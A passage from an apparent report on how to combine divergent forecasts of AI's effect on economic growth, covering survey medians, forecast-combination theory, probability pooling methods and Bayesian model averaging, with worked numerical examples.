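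The growth models are also consistent with a moderate answer. In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, so the rest could still be bottlenecks. Another reason, given by one economist, is that AI raises growth mainly while firms are adopting it. If adoption were complete by 2045, the economy could be much larger but growing at an ordinary rate in 2045–2049. The survey has no growth question for 2030–2044, so both forecasts could miss a boom in those years. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI would make GDP 25% larger by 2050, filling in the missing years with a straight line between the two growth rates.

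A sizeable minority expects much faster growth than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress. A quarter also gave at least a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach about 16%. Respondents with high forecasts for the 2020s mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure if it did.

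The forecasts from the blogger behind Bayesian Investor are among the furthest from the medians. In the institute's February panel, the blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast average growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th of 85%. Growth of 32% would make the economy about 260 times larger after twenty years, and even 11% would make it eight times larger. The blogger expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, with only a couple of years' difference between the two scenarios. For growth up to 2030, the blogger agrees that the dispute is probably about how fast AI spreads. Over longer periods, the blogger argues, capability and adoption can't be separated, because sufficiently capable AI could start and run its own companies without existing firms having to adopt it.

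The surveyed economists expect modest growth mainly because organisations change slowly, but their evidence comes from technologies that could not run an organisation. This is a strong objection to using the survey for the 2040s. It is weaker for the next few years, when AI companies would still need customers, permits and power supplies that they could not create for themselves.

The survey is good evidence that explosive growth is a minority view among people who study the economy or forecast well, even when they assume very capable AI. It says less about how likely such growth is, because the superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a record of predicting changes in the growth rate as large as the one in dispute. A planner who wants a probability for the stress case would learn more from the individual answers above 10% than from any group's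 median.

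## Averaging forecasts: means, medians and pooled distributions

Taking the median is one simple way to turn many forecasts into a single number. Statisticians have looked for better ways since 1969, mostly using forecasts of sales, inflation or next year's growth, which can soon be checked against the outcome. Nobody has a similar track record for forecasts of growth under transformative AI, so only part of this work is useful to a planner.

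### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, found that combining two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers could be more accurate than using either set alone. Combining works because the errors partly cancel. When one forecast is too high and the other too low, a point between them is usually closer to the truth.

Suppose neither forecast is too high or too low on average. The weight on the first forecast that makes the average squared error as small as possible is

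w = (e₂² − r × e₁ × e₂) ÷ (e₁² + e₂² − 2 × r × e₁ × e₂),

and the second forecast gets 1 − w. Here e₁ and e₂ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two forecasts' errors. The correlation between the errors, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

If the first forecast typically misses by 1 percentage point, the second by 2, and the errors are unrelated, the first gets a weight of 0.8. The combination then misses by about 0.9 points, so adding a forecast half as accurate helps a little. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first forecast gets a weight of 1 and the second adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.8, the first gets 1.33 and the second −0.33. The second weight is negative because the second forecast now tends to miss in the same direction as the first, but by more, so the gap between them shows which way the first is probably wrong. Claeskens,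 Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that negative weights appear once the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which is 0.5 in this example.

When two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation, as the lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the sizes of the errors and their correlation from past forecasts. Weights based on these estimates often do worse than a simple average, a finding that economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

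The name comes from *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004), which tested many combination methods on data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a forecast based only on past output growth. Combinations often did better. The most successful ones, including the plain mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of individual forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes similar results elsewhere. In one study of GDP growth and unemployment forecasts, few methods beat the simple average. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data.

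The usual explanation is that estimating the weights costs more accuracy than good weights provide. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations and a second look at some of Stock and Watson's results. Claeskens and colleagues then worked out the theory. In the simplest case, where errors in the weight are unrelated to the forecasts,

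extra squared error = variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts.

Ideal weights often improve only slightly on equal weights. If two forecasts typically miss by 1 and 1.2 points and their errors are unrelated, the average squared error is 0.61 with equal weights and 0.59 with ideal ones. A forecaster who estimates the weight by regression would need about 30 past forecasts with known outcomes to do as well as an equal split. Collecting that many ten-year growth forecasts, made one after another, would take about 300 years.

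*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes this explanation. In its analysis, estimating the weights adds almost no variability to the standard tests of accuracy, but the underlying forecasts are so noisy that the tests can't distinguish good weights from equal ones. Under either explanation, elaborate weights are unlikely to help a planner much.

Changes in the economy make past performance an even poorer guide. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes among the causes of the puzzle, since weights that suited one period may not suit the next. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because weighting by past accuracy would favour a plain 2% trend, whose good record comes from a period before AI could do much of the work.

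*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are ideal under certain conditions, including that all the forecasts are expected to perform equally well. It argues that equal performance is a plausible default when nobody knows which forecasts are better. This default is reasonable for a panel of forecasters who all answered the same question, but much less so for a list of published papers, because the weight on each view then depends on how many papers present it.

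### Three averages of seven estimates

In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. The mean guess was very close to the true weight, and the median was within nine pounds of it. Wang and colleagues find that there is still no agreement on whether the mean or the median is generally the better forecast. The choice makes little difference when the guesses are close together.

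The choice of average matters a great deal for estimates of AI's effect on growth. Seven of the best-known figures, in percentage points a year, are 0.07 (Acemoglu), 0.15 (Arnon), 0.43 (the middle of the OECD team's 2024 range), 0.68 (Aghion and Bunel), 1.5 (Goldman Sachs), 18 (Korinek and Suh) and 30 (GATE). The geometric mean in the table is the seventh root of their product, which reduces the influence of very large numbers. The third column treats each average as extra GDP growth on top of 2% a year. The last column includes two more estimates from Cunningham's compilation, 0.29 for the euro area and 0.2 for Europe.

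| Average | Seven estimates | US GDP after ten years (today = 100) | With the two European estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3 | 243 | 5.7 |
| Median | 0.68 | 130 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 136 | 0.8 |

The seven figures measure different quantities, and the two highest apply only if AI takes over much of the work humans do, so none of these averages is a forecast.

Taking the mean implicitly assigns probabilities to those conditions. Two of the seven figures describe explosive growth, so an equal-weight mean in effect gives it a probability of two in seven, or 29%. None of the seven sources estimated that probability. If another team published a growth model that gave 25%, the mean would rise to 9.5%, although the model would add no evidence about the chance of full automation.

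The median is less sensitive to extremes, but it doesn't reflect how extreme they are. It would still be 0.68 if the two highest figures were 2 and 3 instead of 18 and 30. It also depends on the length of the list, and including the two European studies lowers it by more than a third.

The geometric mean depends on an arbitrary choice between writing forecasts as extra growth and writing them as total growth. If we convert the five low figures to total growth by adding the 2% baseline to each, the geometric mean of all seven is 4.8%. That implies 2.8 points of extra growth instead of 1.1, from the same evidence. A single study that found no effect would also reduce the geometric mean of the extra growth to zero.

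Forecasters often drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. Doing so here gives 4.2, because one of the two very large numbers, 18, remains. Dropping two values from each end gives 0.87, and almost all of the difference comes from removing the 18.

### Three ways to combine distributions

A planning range needs probabilities, so a planner has to combine whole distributions rather than single numbers. The three main methods can give very different results. In an invented example, a slow camp expects growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a fast camp expects 18% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both distributions are normal, and each camp gets a weight of one half.

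The linear pool averages the probabilities that the camps give to each outcome:

pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂.

If the slow camp gives growth above 15% no chance and the fast camp gives it 77%, the pool gives it about 39%.

Quantile averaging works with percentiles instead:

pooled percentile = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₂.

The camps' 90th percentiles are 3.3% and 23.1%, so the combined 90th percentile is 13.2%.

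The logarithmic pool multiplies the two curves together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

pooled curve ∝ f₁^w × f₂^(1−w).

| Method | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th | Peaks | Chance of growth between 7% and 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.2% | 5.2% | 21.4% | 2% and 18% | 5% |
| Quantile averaging | 6.8% | 10.0% | 13.2% | 10% | 77% |
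| Logarithmic pool | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 2.9% | under 1% |

Only the linear pool keeps both peaks. Quantile averaging puts most of the probability around 10%, which the slow camp considers impossible and the fast camp considers unlikely. When every forecast is a bell curve, quantile averaging produces another bell curve, however far apart the forecasts are.

The logarithmic pool is close to the slow camp's forecast because that camp is more certain. A narrow distribution falls so quickly that multiplying by it removes nearly all the probability outside its range. If either camp gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, however likely the other camp thinks the outcome is. Favoring the more certain camp makes sense if that camp knows more, but works badly if it has left out the possibility that its model is wrong.

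The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth will ever exceed 15%. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the simple average is 5.5%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 3.2%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for the simple average. The argument is stronger when one forecast is extreme. In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. If we combine this with a forecaster's estimate of 99%, the simple average is about 50%, but averaging log odds gives roughly 1 in 10^33, because the model's implausibly extreme figure almost entirely determines the result.

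The linear pool has its own drawback. Its mean is the average of the forecasters' means, but its variance has two parts:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Disagreement therefore always widens the pool. For the two camps, the uncertainty they each state contributes 8.5 to the pool's variance and the distance between them contributes 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

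*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* combines the same survey answers using two of these methods. For its main ranges, it takes the median of respondents' answers at each percentile, a variant of quantile averaging. It also reports pooled distributions, which are linear pools with growth capped at 10%.

| Economists' forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 | Medians of the 10th and 90th percentiles | Linear pool, 10th to 90th percentile |
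|---|---|---|
| With rapid AI progress | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |
| Without assuming a scenario | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |

The pooled ranges are a fifth to a third wider. The difference is modest because most economists' individual ranges overlap. In the rapid scenario, the pool also gives more weight to economists who think that scenario likely, so the two columns differ in weighting as well as in averaging method.

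The choice matters more for the AI experts. Their median 90th percentile under rapid progress is about 6.5% for the 2020s, while the 90th percentile of their pool reaches the 10% cap. Taking medians removes the forecasts of the minority who expect very fast growth. If nine forecasters gave the same slow-growth forecast and one gave a fast-growth forecast, the median at every percentile would match the slow-growth forecast.

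### Which method gives honest probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters generally doesn't produce another well-calibrated forecast, as Wang and colleagues explain. When the forecasters differ, this average, called a linear pool, is too wide.

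An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose growth is 2% plus the effects of two unrelated influences, AI's progress and the speed of adoption, each of which typically raises or lowers growth by 1 point. One forecaster knows exactly how AI will progress, and another knows exactly how fast firms will adopt it. Each is uncertain about the influence they don't know, so each gives a standard deviation of 1 point, and both are well calibrated.

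The average of the two forecasters' central forecasts typically misses by only 0.7 points, because each forecaster has information the other lacks. But the linear pool of their distributions has a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, because it counts the differences in their information as extra uncertainty. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 1 point, which is closer to 0.7 but still too wide.

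Ranjan and Gneiting propose correcting the pooled probabilities with a flexible curve. In its simplest form, the curve raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below it. Forecasters have to fit the curve to past results, so it can't help with a ten-year AI forecast. Even with data, the benefit may be small. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that found no substantial difference between such methods and the plain linear pool.

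Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prefer averaging quantiles. They prove that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool but always a smaller variance. In their tests on US professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, quantile averaging did better when the linear pool was too wide and, more surprisingly, when it was too narrow. Karger and colleagues cite this result to support their percentile medians.

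Cooke (2022) analysed 49 studies of expert judgement in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At the 5% significance level, Cooke rejected the quantile average's probabilities as inaccurate in 28 studies, but rejected those of the equal-weight average of probabilities in only 2.

Both results can hold if one group of experts judged its own uncertainty better than the other. Professional forecasters of next year's GDP share much of the same data and get regular feedback, so the extra width of a linear pool is often unnecessary. When experts are overconfident and disagree, that width makes up for uncertainty they left out. Forecasts of transformative AI look more like the second case. Many models give a single path with no range, and Roodman's range assumes that his model is correct. The linear pool therefore seems the safer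 choice for combining camps, while quantile averaging is reasonable among forecasters who broadly agree on how the economy works.

### Estimates that share their mistakes

Averaging many forecasts reduces error only to the extent that the forecasts go wrong for different reasons. With n equally accurate forecasts and a correlation of r between the errors of each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of

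n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

forecasts with unrelated errors. This effective number follows from the formula that Claeskens and colleagues give for the variance of a weighted average.

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 8 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the correlation r between studies is 0.7, eight studies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding another ninety-two would barely raise that number, which cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.43. The 0.7 is an illustration, since nobody can measure the correlation before the outcomes are known.

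But a high value is plausible for estimates of AI's effect, because half of the 14 estimates in Cunningham's table use Acemoglu's framework or a similar calculation, and another builds on Goldman Sachs' figure.

New data do not necessarily make an estimate independent. A study for the European Central Bank that uses Acemoglu's framework added to his inputs by having GPT-4 analyse almost 17,000 tasks across 220 professions. But it still multiplies the tasks affected by the savings on each. If AI's main effect turns out to be faster scientific research, every such estimate will be too low for the same reason.

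Estimates that differ widely may not be independent either. The task-based estimates differ almost tenfold, from 0.07 to 0.68 points. But if AI actually added 5 points a year, their errors would be similar, at −4.93 and −4.32. A planner who saw only the estimates might assume that the spread between them fairly represents the uncertainty.

One response is to average within each family of estimates first and then across families. In the list of seven, the four task-based figures average 0.33, Goldman Sachs' is 1.5, and the two full-automation growth models average 24. The median of these three numbers is 1.5, more than twice the original median, while the mean rises from 7.3 to 8.6. Grouping prevents a method from getting more weight just because more estimates use it. But it gives the growth models a third of the weight, which is as arbitrary as the two-sevenths they had before.

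Surveys can also have correlated errors, because economists read the same research, and everyone in the Karger survey saw the same chart of past growth. If the errors of its 69 economists had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about two independent forecasters. The formula also assumes that the forecasts are right on average. If anchoring on past growth pulled all the answers in one direction, a larger sample would not correct the bias.

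### Whether to average the extremes at all

AI Frontiers objects to averaging because the gap between the forecasts is "not an error term but a disagreement about mechanisms." Galton's crowd all judged the same ox, and their errors scattered around its true weight. Acemoglu's formula and GATE, by contrast, are not noisy measurements of the same thing.

How damaging this is depends on how much harm misses of different sizes do. If the slow camp forecasts 2% growth and the fast camp 18%, a plan for 10% is off by 8 percentage points whichever camp is right. Choosing a camp by coin toss also misses by 8 points on average, since the miss is either zero or 16 points.

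If costs rise with the square of the miss, planning for the middle is clearly better, with a cost of 64 compared with an average of 128 for the coin toss. That assumption might suit a government that can borrow cheaply to cover a small shortfall but faces a crisis after a huge one. If a plan instead works within 3 points of the outcome and fails completely beyond that, the middle always fails and the coin toss succeeds half the time. For example, a power grid or a pension system designed for 10% growth might be useless in both economies. The objection is therefore strong against using the mean as a plan, but it is not a general argument against combining forecasts.

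A linear pool avoids much of the problem because it keeps both camps' peaks and the low probability between them. A planner can test a policy at 2% and at 18% instead of at an average that neither camp expects.

A model that currently looks wrong may still be worth keeping. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) finds that after a sudden shift in the economy, a model that previously added nothing to the others can become the best one. The paper therefore does not rule out averaging across all the models. Its argument applies to sudden shifts in general and doesn't show that AI will cause one, but it is a reason not to drop the growth models just because growth has stayed near 2% so far.

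A planner who refuses to combine the forecasts still gives them weights. AI Frontiers itself says that every budget is an implicit bet on one future. A treasury that plans only for 2% growth in effect gives the fast camp's forecasts a weight of zero.

A small change in the weight can abruptly change a range taken from a linear pool. The table uses the same two camps.

| Weight on the fast camp | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 15% |
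|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 8% |
| 12% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 9% |

Moving the weight from 8% to 12% more than triples the top of the range, although few people could say which weight is right. The same change raises the chance of growth above 15% only from 6% to 9%. When the camps are this far apart, a planner gets a steadier result by basing the range on the slow camp and stating the probability of the fast camp separately.

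## Bayesian model averaging and the shortage of data for its weights

In Bayesian model averaging, a forecaster assigns a probability to each competing model, updates it according to how well the model predicted the data, and uses the updated probabilities as weights. The method has a good record in growth economics. It is much less useful for forecasts of transformative AI, because output varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and because models of explosive growth often predict the same ordinary growth over the next few years as other models do.

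### From prior belief to a weight

The weight on model *j* is

P(j) × p(data | j) ÷ sum over all models of [P(i) × p(data | i)].

P(j) is the prior probability of model j, which the forecaster chooses before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood, p(data | j), is the probability of the observed data under model j. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. Most models contain unknown numbers, such as the share of tasks AI will affect, so the marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data over all the values these numbers could take.

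Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a model that predicts 2% growth and a 20% chance to one that predicts 3.5%. Under either model, actual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the prediction. Growth then turns out to be 3%. The bell curve around 3.5% has a height of 0.252 at that point, and the curve around 2% has a height of 0.213. The weight on the faster model rises to

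0.2 × 0.252 ÷ (0.2 × 0.252 + 0.8 × 0.213) = 23%.

A year of growth much closer to 3.5% than to 2% has moved the weight by only three points.

The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights. Its mean is 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 3.5 = 2.3%. As in any linear pool, the variance is the sum of a within-model part, 1.5² = 2.25, and a between-model part, 0.77 × 0.23 × 1.5² = 0.40, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A forecaster who used only the likelier model would omit the between-model part. Steel (2017) warns in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, a review of the field, that choosing one model in this way typically understates the uncertainty.

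### The penalty for flexible models

Bayesian model averaging gives a model that allows many outcomes a lower weight unless it fits the data much better. Suppose one model allows AI to add anything from 0 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and another allows anything from 0 to 30, with every value in each range equally likely. If AI adds 1 point and statisticians measure this exactly, the odds shift by a factor of 20 towards the narrow model, because the wide one spread its probability over a range 20 times as large.

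For the regressions that growth economists use, Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging*, give the approximation

log marginal likelihood ≈ constant − ½ × [n × log(1 − R²) + p × log n],

where n is the number of observations, p is the number of explanatory variables and R² is the share of the variation they explain. With 72 observations, an extra variable has to reduce the unexplained variation by about 6% to raise the model's weight. With ten observations, it has to reduce it by about a fifth.

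The penalty is sensible in principle but depends on how wide a range the modeller allows for each unknown number. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) give the example of a number that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a prior with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate but divides the model's probability by about ten. This is awkward for a model like GATE, in which the computing power needed for full automation could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 100 million. A wider or narrower range would be just as easy to defend but would change the model's weight.

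More data do not remove the problem, because the weights between models stay sensitive to the priors however large the sample is, according to Steel. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, but this is true of estimates within a single model.

### The record in growth economics

Growth economists adopted the method because they had too many theories to test with data from so few countries. One standard dataset gives average growth in 72 countries from 1960 to 1992, with 41 possible explanations. A model can include or omit each explanation, so there are about two trillion possible models. Steel reports that averaging over these models predicted growth substantially better than relying on a single model, even the most probable one.

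Averaging also changed the answer to the old question of why some countries are rich. Some economists who had tried only a few models, including Acemoglu and his co-authors, concluded that institutions such as property rights were the only robust cause, while others found that trade mattered most. When later researchers averaged over a much larger set of models, they found that institutions, trade and geography were all important.

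The results still depended on the priors. Eicher and colleagues compared twelve priors for each model's parameters and two for the models themselves. The most accurate combination generally gave every model the same prior probability and gave the prior on its parameters about as much weight as a single observation. It also identified the most causes of growth. In another case that Steel describes, two teams used the same data and found opposite effects of government consumption on growth. The later team suspected that its different prior was partly responsible.

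The method has also done well in short-term forecasting. It forecast euro area GDP with smaller errors than two rival methods, and it was the best at predicting extreme outcomes in a comparison of methods for forecasting US inflation and output.

This approach is hard to apply to AI. The growth researchers had three decades of results for each of 72 economies, while forecasters of transformative AI have no completed case. The growth theories were also compatible, since trade can matter without making institutions irrelevant, but forecasts of 2% and 18% growth for the same economy cannot both be right.

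### How many years of output data it would take

Suppose two models predict growth rates that differ by d points, and yearly growth varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of s. A year in which growth is y changes the log odds in favour of model B over model A by

[(y − A's prediction)² − (y − B's prediction)²] ÷ (2s²).

If B is right, this averages d² ÷ (2s²) a year. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derive the same expression as a measure of how far apart two models are. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of 3.0, so a forecaster who starts with even odds needs about

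6 × s² ÷ d² years.

Halving the gap between the models therefore quadruples the wait.

The figures for s come from *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025). In the latest data it uses, the standard deviation of annual US growth is 1.7 percentage points for TFP and 1.5 for output per hour. The table converts each estimate of AI's effect into both measures, assuming that labour receives 60% of income.

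| Estimates compared | Gap in TFP growth, points | Years to reach 20 to 1 | Gap in output per hour, points | Years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu | 0.83 | 25 | 1.38 | 7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, and Acemoglu | 0.61 | 47 | 1.02 | 13 |
| Goldman Sachs, and Aghion and Bunel | 0.22 | 360 | 0.37 | 100 |
| Arnon and Acemoglu | 0.08 | 2,700 | 0.13 | 760 |

Output per hour separates the estimates sooner because it also reflects added equipment. But the conversion assumes firms have already bought that equipment, which is doubtful over seven years.

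Telling forecasts apart by GDP growth would also take years. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected growth of 3.3% with rapid AI progress and 2.0% with slow progress. *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* puts the standard deviation of annual US GDP growth at 2.7 points from 1960 to 1983 and 1.6 points from 1984 to 2001. Distinguishing the two forecasts would take about 9 years if growth were as stable as in the later period and 26 years if it were as volatile as in the earlier one.

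All these figures are optimistic. They are the times at which the *average* log odds reach 3.0, and luck can easily make the wait longer. At that point there is still an 11% chance that the data favour the wrong model. To have a 90% chance of odds of at least 20 to 1, a forecaster would have to wait 2.7 times as long. The calculation also assumes that AI's full effect starts in the first year and stays constant, and that each year's departure from the trend is unrelated to the next year's.

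The most generous assumption is that everyone knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Goto and colleagues estimate that trend growth in both measures was not far from 2% until about 1970, fell to almost zero by 1980, recovered, and was close to 1% by 2022. If the no-AI trend is uncertain by b points, the average log odds after n years are only

d² ÷ [2 × (s²/n + b²)].

More years of data reduce the first term in the inner brackets but not the second. If b is half a point, separating Goldman Sachs' estimate from Acemoglu's using output per hour takes over 30 years instead of 7. For Aghion and Bunel against Acemoglu, the odds cannot exceed about 8 to 1 however long the forecaster waits, because a slightly better no-AI trend would look the same as a larger effect of AI.

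The data are also revised for years. Revisions made more than five years after the first release are typically about 0.4 percentage points for a year's TFP growth and 0.7 for growth in output per hour. Estimates of trend growth can change much more. The Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2%, later lowered it to 0.6%, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0%. In the model that Goto and colleagues use, twelve more years of data still leave 36% of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) about the TFP trend in a given year, and 26% for output per hour.

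Economists faced a similar problem when long-run productivity growth shifted in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, find that such shifts are hard to distinguish from temporary fluctuations while they are happening.

### Why quiet years say little about explosive growth

Models of explosive growth are hard to test by comparison because most of them do not predict explosive growth for this year. If one model predicted 18% growth this year and another predicted 2%, a single year of data would be enough to choose between them. But most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also argues, so growth can stay ordinary until automation is far advanced.

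In an invented model, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, and the addition doubles every two years. The example assumes that actual growth stays ordinary. The table shows the average effect on a forecaster who initially gave the model a 5% probability, using the lower standard deviation of 1.6 points.

| Ordinary years so far | Extra growth the model predicted for the latest year, points | Odds shift against the model | Remaining belief in the model |
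|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.06 to 1 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 7 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 11 | 3.2 | 54 to 1 | 0.1% |

Five years without an acceleration provide almost no evidence for or against the model. Nearly all the evidence comes once the model predicts an obvious acceleration, and if the model is right, planners will have little time left to prepare by then.

Even this example overstates how well the method works, because it fixes the date of the acceleration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of an explosion within fifty years and considers every starting date equally likely. Ten years without any sign of one rule out a fifth of the dates, but the overall chance falls only to about 4%. The chance that it begins in the next ten years was 1% at the start and is still about 1%.

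Versions of a model that predict an early growth explosion can fail quickly. Ordinary growth in 2027 would be enough to reject GATE's default settings, which predict 23% world growth that year. But other settings delay the explosion, and Bayesian averaging over all of them would shift weight to the later dates without reducing GATE's overall weight much.

### When every model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that one of the models is true. Steel considers it more realistic in economics to assume that none is. In that case, Yao and colleagues explain, Bayesian model averaging with enough data concentrates its weight on the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better.

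Suppose AI really adds 1 point a year to output per hour, while one model predicts 0.12 and another predicts 1.5. The second model is closer. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, the odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 after about 26 years on average and keep growing. A weighted forecast would be right on average if it gave the second model 64% and the first 36%. Under Bayesian averaging, the second model's weight keeps rising past 64% towards 100%, so the combined forecast ends up half a point too high.

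Two equally bad models can produce the same false certainty by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses a case that works like a coin toss, in which one model puts the probability of heads at 20% and the other at 80%. If the coin is fair, neither model deserves more belief than the other, but each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of four. After fifty tosses, there is a 32% chance that the odds favour one of them by at least 65,000 to 1.

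Oelrich and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in a model of the economy that many central banks use as a starting point. Its creators, Smets and Wouters, had compared nine versions, and one received a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial datasets made by reshuffling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one version had a probability above 99%, but the winner varied among five versions. Smets and Wouters seem not to have put much weight on the 99% result, because they kept using a version with a probability of 1%.

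Overconfidence is most likely when the models differ widely, have many adjustable parameters they do not share, and understate how variable the data are. A comparison of Acemoglu's formula with GATE would have at least the first two problems. Oelrich and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both see advantages in building one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases, with a continuous range between them. Jones and Tonetti's model partly does this, since the speed of automation determines whether it produces slow growth or an explosion. But a larger model still needs a prior for the speed of automation.

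### Choosing weights by how well the mixture predicts

Stacking drops the question of which model is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and notes the probability each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for all the observations, the forecaster chooses the weights that maximise

sum over observations of log [w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …],

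where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In the example where AI adds 1 point, a simpler version of stacking that minimises squared errors would settle near the right weights of 64% and 36%.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, with enough data, stacking is the best choice in the Bayesian sense if the true model is not on the list of candidate models but a forecaster could in principle specify it. The proof does not cover cases where nobody can specify the true model, which is probably the situation with transformative AI.

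Prediction pools apply the same idea to forecasts made in sequence, each using only the data available at the time. Steel describes work by Geweke and Amisano in which adding a clearly inferior model to a pool substantially improved the pool's predictions. An inferior model can help if it does well in the few periods when the others fail, but forecasters can estimate that benefit only from data that include such periods.

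The data contain no periods of explosive growth on which to score the models. If a slow model and an explosive model assign the same probability p to the growth observed in a past year, their mixture scores log p for that year whatever the weights are. If this holds for every past year, stacking cannot choose between them. If the slow model fitted slightly better in every year, stacking would give it all the weight, and the planner's range would exclude explosive growth.

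Bayesian predictive synthesis is more flexible, because it treats each forecast as the opinion of an expert who may be biased or may repeat what others say. The combined distribution for growth y is

∫ α(y | x₁, …, x_K) × h₁(x₁) × … × h_K(x_K) dx₁ … dx_K.

The distributions h₁ to h_K come from the K forecasters. The synthesis function, α, is the planner's view of what growth is likely to be if the forecasts are x₁ to x_K. A planner who thinks that task-based estimates are half a point too low because they omit faster research can build that correction into α. The planner can also use α to count several estimates based on the same computer vision study as little more than one.

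*On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (Masuda and Irie, 2024) supplies proofs missing from the literature and lists many uses of the method for GDP and inflation. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues, 2023) shows that predictive synthesis includes a range of existing pooling methods. Forecasters usually make α a regression whose coefficients change over time, but Chernis and colleagues used decision trees instead and improved forecasts of euro area growth and US inflation. They could learn α from a long series of forecasts and outcomes, but a planner has no such series for a decade of transformative AI and would have to set α by judgement.

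### How much the prior matters

With so little evidence, the weight on explosive growth stays close to the planner's initial choice. The table shows how three starting weights affect a forecast for a year late enough that explosive growth would have begun if it was going to. It uses the same slow and fast camps as the pooling examples (2% and 18% growth, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 percentage points).

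| Prior on explosive growth | Mean forecast | Standard deviation, points | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 15% | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.9 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 3.7 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 6.7 | 18.0% | 15.5% | 16.7% |

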